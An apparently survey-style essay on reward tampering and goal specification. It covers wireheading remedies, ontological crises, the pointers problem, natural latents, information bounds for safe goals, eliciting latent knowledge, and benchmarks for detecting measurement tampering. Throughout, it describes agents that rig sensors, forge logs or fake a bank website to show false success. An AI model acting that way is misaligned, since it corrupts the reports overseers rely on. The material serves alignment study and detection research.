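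The results for both agents depend on the reward function being private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

The two learning agents can plan for corrections before they happen, but they have other problems. A direct learner has an incentive to learn more about the user's preferences and might interrogate the user by force. Its designers also have to give it a rule for how strongly each piece of user information supports each possible goal, because it never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn the rule from experience. If the rule is wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction. The counterfactual agent doesn't need this rule, but it may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

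These designs stop the agent from gaining by changing the reward function, but a fixed function can still receive false inputs. To address this, Everitt and colleagues examine Hibbard's idea, which they call *belief-based rewards*, of giving the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent with such rewards has no incentive to change its predictive model if the model is private and the agent plans as though the model will stay the same.

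The reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If further training changed the representation, the same reward function could start rewarding the opposite behavior. The agent could also exploit the function by adopting beliefs that the function misinterprets. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the apricot only if some future observation could reveal whether the apricot is there. Everitt and colleagues leave turning their designs into practical algorithms to future work.

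### Treating reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* tries to combine the convenience of a reward signal with a goal defined over states of the world. The agent uses rewards to learn which utility function its designers have in mind, so the designers only have to supply a set of possible functions and a probability for each. This is a version of Dewey's *value learning*, in which an agent updates the probabilities of possible utility functions as it gains experience.

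Treating reward as evidence is not enough by itself, as an example with a chess-playing agent shows. The agent can choose between a neutral position and losing, and it considers two utility functions that both value the neutral position at 0. The correct function, to which the agent assigns a probability of 2/3, values a loss at −1. The other has a probability of 1/3 and values a loss at 1.

The agent can also set its sensor to always report a reward of 1. If it loses the game with the sensor set this way, it will see a reward that the first function rules out and conclude that the second function is correct and that losing is worth 1. Since the neutral position is worth only 0, the agent plans to lose and corrupt its own evidence. The paper proves that an unconstrained agent of this type always values actions exactly as a reward maximizer does.

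The proposed remedy compares two of the agent's beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report reward r in state s, taking any tampering into account. C(r | s) is the probability that the correct utility of s is r, which equals the total probability of all utility functions that give s this value. The agent may take an action a only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the agent thinks a could lead to.

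After a loss, C assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. With the sensor rigged, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, so the rule forbids the plan without anyone having to tell the agent which actions count as tampering. The rule still allows the agent to lose with a working sensor, but the expected reward is then 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

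The rule builds on a principle from Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, which studies agents that manipulate how they learn their values. An agent's choice of action should not change what it expects to believe about the correct utility function. By analogy, deciding to look inside a fridge tells a person nothing about whether it contains milk, but seeing milk does. Under the rule, the value of an action becomes

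V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

summed over all states s and utility functions u. The reward no longer appears in this formula, so the agent cannot gain by altering it. It still learns from the rewards it receives.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The case for the design assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree in every state where the sensor works properly, that at least one action satisfies the rule, and that the sensor works properly unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. The rule allows some harmless distortions. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the rule in the neutral position, where both utility functions predict 0.

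In a small simulation with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, the reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor falsely reported the highest reward of 3. The constrained agent worked out suitable probabilities for the utility functions from two states known to have a working sensor. With most settings, the rule then allowed it to choose only states without distortion. The paper leaves open whether the method works when the two sets of beliefs agree only approximately, when none of the possible utility functions fits, or when the agent takes many actions.

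The setup also assumes that the person giving the reward judges the state correctly, so distortion can enter only between that judgment and the agent. The proof does not cover a plastic apricot that fools the observer, because the reward is then wrong before any sensor is involved.

### Pointing at the cause of a reading

Designers therefore still need a way to show an agent which feature of the world they mean. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a teacher who sorts objects into strawberries and other things while an AI watches through a webcam. The teacher means that a nearby cause of the image is a strawberry, but the AI receives only pixels and may learn that certain arrangements of pixels are strawberries. It could then achieve its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam.

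In Arbital's article on environmental goals, Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out two approaches and illustrates them with a toy problem. Engineers first limit a system's actions and later widen their range, which gives the system easier ways to get reward without an apricot. The test is realistic only if the system can eventually interfere with every sensory channel, for instance by putting a television screen in front of a sensor. Otherwise, a system might seem to have learned to pursue apricots when it had only learned to pursue one sensor reading that always happened to be correct.

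In the first approach, *causal identification*, the designers assume that a causal model, such as a network of variables linked by probabilities, can describe the environment. While the system can't yet interfere with the signals, they identify the variable that stands for the apricot. They then need a training method that produces an agent that pursues this variable, even after it becomes able to break the link between the variable and the agent's sensors. Arbital specifies these requirements but doesn't provide an algorithm that meets them.

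The second approach is to train the system to avoid tampering. The engineers repeatedly widen its range of actions, and each time the system finds a new way to get reward without an apricot, an extra signal marks the reward as fake. Later they turn this signal off and continue to widen the range, hoping the system has learned a general rule against fake rewards. The system must also get better at producing apricots as its range grows, because otherwise the engineers could pass the test by switching off its learning. They can't keep the extra signal as a permanent safeguard, since a sufficiently capable system could interfere with that too.

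Yudkowsky thought the second approach, training against tampering, was much closer to something researchers could try with existing software, but he had more hope for the first. An agent that had identified apricots as its goal should keep pursuing them even if someone else tampered with the reward button. An agent trained against tampering might have learned only to avoid interfering with its own signals, and so have no guidance for when others interfere. He thought that, in the best case, a system might learn to identify causes because this helps it avoid tampering.

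A later forum post, *Half-baked idea*, tries to fill the gap in the first approach. An AI watches a room full of animals through a camera, and its designers want it to care about the animals rather than their images. The post proposes that the AI look for a world model containing as many objects as possible that resemble the animals on the screen in properties such as size, relative speed and continuous movement. Since the world contains many such objects that never appear on camera, the best model should include real animals and not just moving pixels. The models' complexity would need a limit, because otherwise the AI could add any number of such objects to any model.

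A reader objected that the AI might apply the description to atoms or individual cells, and that the method leaves too much work to whoever writes the description. The post describes the proposal as informal and full of gaps, and raises the question of whether Hibbard's paper ignores the main problem by assuming that specifications can be matched with a learned model.

### How feedback brings indicators back

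Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is that an agent that predicts and maximizes its reward has an incentive to take over whatever supplies the reward. Observation-utility agents solve it. The hard problem appears when such an agent's utility function depends on what people want. The designers then have to define something like "how much the human likes the plan", and the agent can usually manipulate whatever fits the definition.

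*Approval-directed agents* are one response to the hard problem. They choose each action by how much a person would approve of it, and do not plan ahead to maximize total approval. This removes the incentive to take several steps to gain more approval later. But they need a learned model of human judgment, which may be wrong, and they may perform worse than agents that plan ahead.

Demski shows how the same difficulty arises when a system learns a goal about the world. Suppose people try to teach an AI to build bridges by giving it labeled examples. A classifier that works on camera images will accept a video of bridge-building. The trainers can add examples of such tricks labeled as failures, but they can't anticipate every one, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning.

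The trainers could instead let the AI learn a model of the world first and then apply the classifier to states in that model. This is a large improvement. When the AI thinks of a new way to fool its camera, the classifier may reject it for the right reason, which is that no bridge gets built. If the AI's model of the world changes, the trainers can refit the classifier to the original examples.

However, another interpretation of the labels always fits at least as well. The classifier might learn that "building a bridge" means "being one of the situations that people labeled as bridge-building for this system". Suppose the trainers mislabel two of 1,000 examples. The intended meaning agrees with 998 labels, while the other interpretation agrees with all 1,000. If the trainers make no mistakes, the two fit equally well. They can't add an example that rules out the wrong interpretation, because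 they would have to label it as both a success and a failure.

The trainers hoped that the label, a reading M(o), would identify an outcome, G(s). Applying the classifier to a world model doesn't remove this indicator, because the model also contains the people doing the labeling. An AI that learned the wrong interpretation of the labels would still have a goal over the state of the world, but that goal would concern the measuring process.

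Alex Turner's account of reinforcement learning may offer a way around this. If reward only strengthens the computations that led to it, training might produce an agent that cares about bridges even though the labels fit another goal equally well. The designers would then need to know which computations their training strengthens, and they can't learn that from the labels alone. A commenter on Demski's post similarly hoped that more humanlike concepts might make the method work. Demski shared the intuition but thought the feedback itself would have to change.

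Demski himself suggests asking people to judge made-up cases as well as recorded ones. A case could describe a world where someone builds a bridge but nobody is there to label it. If people call this bridge-building, their answer counts against the interpretation based on labels. People can answer usefully only if they understand the case, so the AI would have to explain its model of the world in terms they can follow. Demski considered this a difficult problem in its own right and was not sure exactly how the method should work.

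## How goals defined over the world fail

An agent that ranks plans by what it predicts will happen in the world has no reason to fool its own sensors, but its goal can go wrong even when every sensor works perfectly. The agent's world model may have no concept that matches the one its designers had in mind. The goal may also leave out things the designers care about, and specifying a complete goal may take more information than they can supply.

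### When the agent replaces its world model

Even if designers assign a value to each state in the agent's world model, the agent may later replace that model with a more accurate one. The new model may lack the states or objects that the goal refers to, and the agent cannot evaluate plans until it can work out what the goal now means. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. An *ontology* here is the set of states and objects in a model, and an *ontology shift* is a change in the model's concepts.

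De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics atoms are not clearly defined objects, so if the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may not include them. The region is as warm as before, but the agent can no longer calculate how well it is doing.

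A goal over readings, such as AIXI's, doesn't have this problem, because the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc still prefers a goal over the world, but designers then have to translate it whenever the model changes.

He proposes a way to automate the translation. Let φ(s | t) be the probability that state t in the new model corresponds to state s in the old one. The agent can then value each new state by

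U_new(t) = Σ φ(s | t) · U_old(s),

summed over all the old states. To find φ, a program searches for it together with a second map that runs in the opposite direction. It looks for the pair of maps with which each model best reproduces the other's predictions, both about the effects of actions and about what the agent will observe. The names of the states play no part in the search.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new right end to the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand there. It matched the center of the new corridor to each of the two middle positions of the old one with a probability of about one half.

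If the agent's goal had been the second position from the left, the same map would assign a value of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the new middle position. This may be sensible, but the designers never decided how much to value a position they didn't know existed. The right end is an easier case because the agent can see when it is there under either model. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions.

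### Goals stated in human concepts

An agent that serves people also has to connect its model of the world with theirs. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values depend on latent variables in people's world models, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which people infer from what they see and hear. People care about the real condition of these things, even when they will never learn it. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily.

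This causes trouble when a person's model is wrong. Wentworth imagines someone who wants ghosts to be happy in reality and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If an AI adopts the person's model, it can make sense of the goal but will predict the world badly. If it uses a better model, "happy ghosts" may have no meaning in that model. The *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

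The apricot machine could have a milder version of this problem if its designers had never thought about apricot-plum hybrids. A model that sorts fruit by appearance might classify a hybrid as an apricot, while one that sorts by genes might not. Even with accurate sensors and predictions, the machine could serve hybrids for years, and the designers' concept of an apricot might not settle whether it had succeeded.

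Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem. In another of the essay's examples, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. A genocide is taking place in some of these worlds, but few of the pictures show it. She gives a low rank only to the worlds where she sees mass graves in a news report, so the AI learns that she prefers mass killings to stay out of the news. The AI could instead ask her to rank descriptions of its possible actions, but she can't predict all their consequences. Some actions may not fit into her model of the world at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Observing her behavior isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how much she values things she cannot affect, such as the happiness of strangers she will never meet.

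A commenter who had earlier described the same problem objected to imposing a general rule for matching one model to another. The commenter argued that the AI should instead act on beliefs that the person trusts. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't, it may make plans that she would reject, even if it understands her values perfectly. If she trusts the AI's model, an AI that starts from her beliefs will trust it too, so nothing is lost. The commenter meant the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, because their actual beliefs are often irrational. People have found out before that something they valued doesn't exist, and an AI could learn how they think it should respond in such cases. This approach gives the person authority over how her values apply to the AI's model, but the AI has to learn what she would endorse on reflection, which nobody can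 observe directly.

### Concepts that different models share

Some human concepts probably correspond to something in the world. Trees form a pattern that repeats in many places, so an AI with a very different model could still discover that examining one tree provides information about others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They look for conditions that guarantee a match, meaning that Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses.

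Both agents' latent variables must satisfy *mediation*, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable, so it accounts for everything they have in common. Alice's must also satisfy *redundancy*, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable *natural* if it satisfies both conditions. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two widely separated parts of the gas. Each part reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part give no further information about the other.

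If Alice's latent variable is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it must be part of what they have in common. Bob's latent variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition guarantees this. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because each accounts for everything the two share. Alice's can be a function of his in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own.

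The result helps with de Blanc's temperature example. Any model that makes the same predictions about the two parts of the gas, and explains the connection between them, must contain enough information to work out the temperature, even if it doesn't represent atoms. However, the theorem proves only that a translation exists, and the designers still have to find it inside a large learned model.

The guarantee also holds when there are small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and records the median, then repeats this. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two medians differ only about 2 percent of the time. Any variable that explains the connection between the two batches, such as the coin's bias, must therefore almost determine the median. The exact bias doesn't satisfy redundancy, because 1,000 flips give only an estimate of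 it.

There is some evidence that shared concepts are common. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have identified most of the likely meanings before hearing the word. Neural networks seem to represent many human concepts, and different networks seem to develop similar representations. But Wentworth and Lorell note that a natural latent variable does not always exist. Redundancy is also hard to satisfy for many things people value. Whether a smile is sincere, for example, may make no difference to most of what an observer sees. A goal about temperature is therefore probably easier to translate than one about happiness.

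### Plans that the model overrates

Even if the goal refers to the right thing, the agent may choose a plan because its world model overestimates how well the plan will achieve that goal. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the error in the world model instead of a sensor.

Suppose the apricot machine correctly estimates that an ordinary plan works 90 percent of the time. It also considers 1,000 unusual plans that each work half the time, and its estimates for these have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 estimates is then about 95 percent on average, and the machine chooses an unusual plan nearly nine times in ten. Whenever it does, it has estimated the plan's chance of success at above 90 percent, but the real chance of getting an apricot is only 50 percent.

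This machine has a reason to correct the mistake because only real apricots satisfy its goal, unlike a planner that holds up a picture to its camera. If it sees that the plate is empty, it can lower its estimate and try something else. This works for plans that the machine can repeat and whose failure it can observe, but not for a plan that permanently changes the world on the first attempt.

### Attributes left out of the goal

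An agent that understands its goal and predicts perfectly can still do harm if the goal is incomplete, as the AI did when it raised air pressure by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies goals that name only some of the things people care about.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the world has L attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The agent's goal depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the goal's value rises with each of these. They prove that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it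 slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the goal. This would raise the goal's value, so the agent could not have finished optimizing.

Suppose the agent has 100 units to divide among four attributes, and each attribute is worth the square root of the units it receives. An equal division is worth 4 × √25 = 20. If the goal includes only two of the attributes, the agent gives each of them 50 units and the others nothing. The result is worth 2 × √50, or about 14.1.

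This example rescales one from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a system recommends online content, and adds the condition that no attribute can fall below zero. The four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the goal.

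Optimization can help at first. Suppose revenue starts with 4 units, engagement with 16, and diversity and well-being with 40 each, for a total worth of about 18.6. Moving units to revenue and engagement can raise this to 20, when each attribute has 25 units. But the goal's value keeps rising as the agent takes more from diversity and well-being, so the agent continues, and the total worth falls to 14.1. This rise and fall resembles the results with reward models, although here the agent measures everything correctly.

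The loss is limited here because an attribute with no units is worth zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions for unlimited loss. For any given amount of value, the possible states worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. This roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The lowest possible level of an omitted attribute must also be low enough. Under these conditions, the final state can be arbitrarily bad, no matter which attributes the goal names or how the agent optimizes.

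Replacing the square root with the natural logarithm gives an example, because the logarithm falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. An equal division is then worth 12.9. If the omitted attributes can fall to 1 unit each, the agent's final state is worth 7.8. If they can fall to 0.01 units, it is worth −1.4, and lower minimums reduce its value further. The logarithm better describes things that people cannot do without, such as breathable air.

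One remedy is to have the agent keep every unnamed attribute at its current level. Any progress on the goal is then a real improvement, but the designers have to protect many attributes they have not listed. Another remedy is to change the goal regularly. This can't help if the agent might waste unlimited resources for a tiny gain, because the only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. If the agent doesn't waste resources, people can name the attributes that currently matter most to them and choose new ones before the agent goes too far. The agent must change the world slowly enough for them to react, and it must let them change its goal.

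Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the goal includes only the attribute where an extra unit is worth the most and the one where it is worth the least, and the agent leaves the rest alone. In the recommendation example, the agent first evens out revenue and diversity at 22 units each, then engagement and well-being at 28 each. Two more exchanges bring all four attributes to 25. This works only if people know at each step which attribute the agent is neglecting most, even if that attribute is hard to measure.

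### Naming more variables

A natural reply is that designers should avoid vague words such as "good" and specify the variables they mean. If an employer pays salespeople by the number of cars they sell, the salespeople may sell at a loss, but the employer could have anticipated this and included profit in the target. Similarly, the reply goes, designers could imagine in advance how each goal might go wrong and add the missing variables until nothing important was left out.

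The square-root example supports this up to a point. Naming three of the four attributes gives a result worth 17.3, compared with 20 for naming all four. With 100 units and 100 attributes, naming 99 of them gives a result worth 99.5 instead of 100. A careful list may therefore be good enough for a limited task with familiar effects. If worth is logarithmic, however, omitting a single attribute can make the loss unlimited, even from a long list.

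A complete list of variables also doesn't determine how much of one is worth giving up for another. Suppose the goal names all four attributes but adds up their units instead of the square roots, and weights one attribute at 1.01 and the others at 1. The agent puts all 100 units into that one attribute, which is worth only 10, less than the 14.1 from a goal that omits two attributes and values the other two correctly. The employer likewise has to decide how much profit each sale is worth. Even then, a salesperson might do best by misleading customers about the condition of the cars.

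Adding "satisfied customers" to the target would address that problem, but the employer would have to define satisfaction or measure it. Defining it in terms of the state of the world raises the pointers problem, and a survey score is an indicator that salespeople can influence.

People may also be unable to write down everything they value. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that value systems are very complex and mostly implicit. An organism's sense of good and bad comes from many mechanisms that evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different situations. The paper concludes that no single utility function can represent them all. This objection applies to specifying human values as a whole, and is weaker for a goal with narrow effects. The paper also argues that AI systems have no drive to maintain themselves and so do not value their own survival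 or growth at the expense of others. But the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such drive either, and it still reduces the attributes missing from its goal as far as it can.

### How much information a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much designers would have to specify. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which reward an agent for the outcome it produces, regardless of how. A true reward function r* rates every outcome between −1 and 1. The agent instead maximizes a fixed proxy, r̂, and knows its environment well enough to find the best policy for that proxy. The *mutual information* I(r*; r̂) measures how many bits the proxy contains about the true reward. If the designers describe what they want in a fixed-length message, the message must have at least this many bits.

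Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing random behavior with the capable pursuit of a random goal. A robot controlled by a random neural network would probably fall over and do little good or harm. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random reward function would be far more dangerous, because it might rearrange the world into something nobody wanted. Let V̄ be the average true reward when a capable agent maximizes the best objective that designers could choose without any information, and let σ̄ be its standard deviation. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and the value of the best uninformed behavior.

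Theorem 1 gives the minimum information that the proxy needs for the agent to reach the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the *attainability* of the outcome that is easiest to attain, meaning a capable agent's chance of producing that outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might be in. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with the given probabilities:

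D(a ‖ b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The bound grows as 1/p because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to produce. They need to specify enough safe outcomes that the agent can probably produce one of them. In a simple version of the proof, the outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, and the agent can reach the outcomes in only one group, which the designers cannot identify beforehand. The agent chooses the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in enough of the groups to meet the threshold. Since the true rewards in one group give no information about those in another, the designers have to supply about D bits for each group separately.

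Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and attainability is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is roughly the size of a novel in plain text. If people conveyed it only by choosing between pairs of outcomes, they would need at least 4 million choices, because each choice provides at most one bit. This would be laborious but feasible.

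Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice. In their example, a coding agent's outcomes are complete records of the prompts, data and logs it will observe. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. However, the bound depends on the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much less than that needed to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes only about 10 bits.

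D also grows slowly as safe outcomes become rarer. If the baseline falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, D rises only from about 4 bits to 14. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. Safe outcomes might be that rare if nearly all possible records were meaningless data, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are. Lower attainability raises the bound faster. With an attainability of one in a trillion, the original example would need about half a terabyte.

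### Whether preferences generalize

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that people like an apricot on the plate at noon would then reveal nothing about whether they like one there a second later. Real preferences are not like this, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. Their Theorem 2 divides the outcomes into cells. Outcomes within a cell have the same true reward, but the rewards of different cells are still independent. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the agent's chance of producing any outcome in the easiest cell.

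How much this lowers the bound depends on whether the outcomes in a cell tend to be attainable together. Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes are usually about equally attainable. In an environment without randomness, if an agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the original example still needs 4 million bits. But suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, and the agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach each of them. It can then reach at least one outcome in a given cell 63 percent of the time, and the bound drops to about 6 bits. Real environments probably lie between these extremes, so the theorem doesn't settle whether designers could supply enough information.

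Preferences also generalize across cells, since a person who wants to avoid one kind of disaster probably wants to avoid many others. Marklund and colleagues leave this generalization to future work, and they assume that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain. But human preferences developed in a particular world, and many outcomes that people like resemble that world, so a real agent might infer something about what people want from what is possible.

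If these assumptions fail, a safe goal might need less information than the theorem requires, but a short goal would not necessarily be safe. Marklund and colleagues also point out that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they have found it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. This simpler point is a better answer to the advice to name more variables.

### Weaker optimization of an imperfect goal

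A proxy with little information can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too strongly. Marklund and colleagues prove this in a third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law. Their agent chooses a mix of policies that maximizes

λ · (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting mix),

where λ is the optimization pressure. When λ is zero, the agent chooses at random from the best uninformed policies. For any amount of information above zero, there is some proxy with no more than that amount, and some positive λ, that make the agent perform better than it would at zero.

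The proof uses a proxy that adds random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. As λ rises slightly above zero, the noise is as likely to favor a bad policy as a good one, so its effects cancel out on average. The scaled-down copy therefore shifts the mix towards better policies, provided the starting policies sometimes differ in value.

The theorem doesn't give the value of λ that designers should use, and the improvement it guarantees may be tiny. It is consistent with the early rise in gold scores in the experiments with reward models. However, limiting optimization can limit how useful a system becomes. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Marklund and colleagues suggest that people keep updating the goal while the agent works. Their bound applies only to a goal fixed in advance. It also may not apply to systems that developers train and then deploy with fixed parameters, since these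 systems don't explicitly maximize an objective while in use.

Replacing a goal over the world with a goal over readings would not avoid the bound, because the theorem's outcomes can be histories of observations, as they are for the coding agent. Marklund and colleagues instead contrast consequentialist objectives with those that judge an agent's actions directly, such as by how well it imitates people. If outcomes are histories of observations, even the true reward r* depends only on readings, so a perfect copy of it would give working software the same score as broken software with convincingly forged logs.

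## Detecting when good readings are false

Genuine logs and well-forged logs can look the same to a person, but an AI system that predicts them may process them differently. For example, to predict that a camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it, a model must account for whatever fooled the camera. If people could extract this information, they could recognize a false reading without seeing the outcome. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of extracting it. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model uses internally but does not reveal in its predictions.

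### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center, imagine a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. Its owners can watch the diamond through a camera but don't know how to operate all the machines, so they leave this to an AI. One model takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI searches for the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

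Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might keep a thief out and another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet the predicted videos would look equally good. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but a capable enough system might fool them all. The owners would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

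Their alternative is to give the predictor's network a second output, the *reporter*, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter has access to the predictor's calculations about what is happening. If it answers no, the owners reject the plan without needing to understand how the trick would have worked.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. They could start with a weak AI whose actions they can follow, including some clumsy attempts at tampering, and train the reporter on their own answers. They would then have to hope that the reporter also answers honestly about plans they can't follow.

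### Reporting the world or predicting a person's belief

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while the person's might record only whether the diamond is in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's network and converts its position into the person's terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them.

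| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief visibly hangs a photograph in front of the camera, then takes it | A photograph of a diamond | No | No |
| A thief alters the camera in a way no person could notice, then takes it | A diamond | No | Yes |

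The reporters disagree only in the last case, which people can't label correctly. As with Demski's bridge-building classifier, correct labels fit both interpretations, and mistaken labels fit the wrong one better, here the human simulator. Even without mistaken labels, it isn't clear which reporter training would produce.

This argument doesn't show that the human simulator is the more likely result. Christiano and colleagues propose a training strategy, look for any plausible situation in which it fails, and count a single such situation against it. They grant that an honest reporter might be more natural to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. Real networks will also be messier than their example, although Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would make honesty easier to train.

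The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal based on pairs of worlds in which the camera shows the same thing but the diamond is safe in only one. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could learn to respond to some other hidden difference between the worlds, such as the presence of a thief, without tracking the diamond.

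### Real and fake positives

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns a narrower version of the problem into an experiment. The outcome is always a yes-or-no fact, measured by several readings. Each example consists of a text, the readings and the true outcome, which the detection methods don't see during training.

The *trusted set* contains cases simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so every reading matches the outcome. The *untrusted set* contains harder cases, in which some readings are false and nobody knows which. An example whose readings are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not. A developer might collect the trusted set from a system trained to imitate people, when its behavior is easy to follow, and the untrusted set after training the system further by reinforcement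 learning.

| Dataset | Outcome | Readings | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A list in a Python program still contains a diamond object | The greatest shine and hardness in the list, and whether its printed description mentions a diamond | The program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock, and rewrites the functions that report shine and print the description |
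| Generated stories | An AI in a story really reaches its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI builds a copy of the bank's website and forges the records |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition, which triggers three changes to it | Whether the changed text contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Other conditions trigger similar changes |
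| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | The results of several tests | A function for adding two numbers doubles the first one, and the tests try only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. Of the untrusted examples, 40 percent are real positives, 10 percent are fake positives, 35 percent have only negative readings, and 15 percent have mixed readings. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" outcome, so a method could score well by matching GPT-4's judgment.

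Roger and colleagues score each method by its *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a random real positive a higher score than a random fake one. Suppose a detector gives three real positives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fake ones 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks five of the six real-fake pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a result below 0.5 means the detector tends to score fakes higher than real positives. The measure excludes cases where the outcome is good but the readings are bad, because an AI trained to produce good readings has no incentive to create them.

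### Searching the predictor for signs of tampering

Most of the methods begin with a language model trained to predict the readings. The model makes each prediction by first computing *activations*, long lists of numbers that may contain information about the true outcome. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input.

A probe trained on the trusted set, where the labels are correct, may learn to detect good readings instead of good outcomes, because the two always agree there. On the stories, this approach scored well below 0.5.

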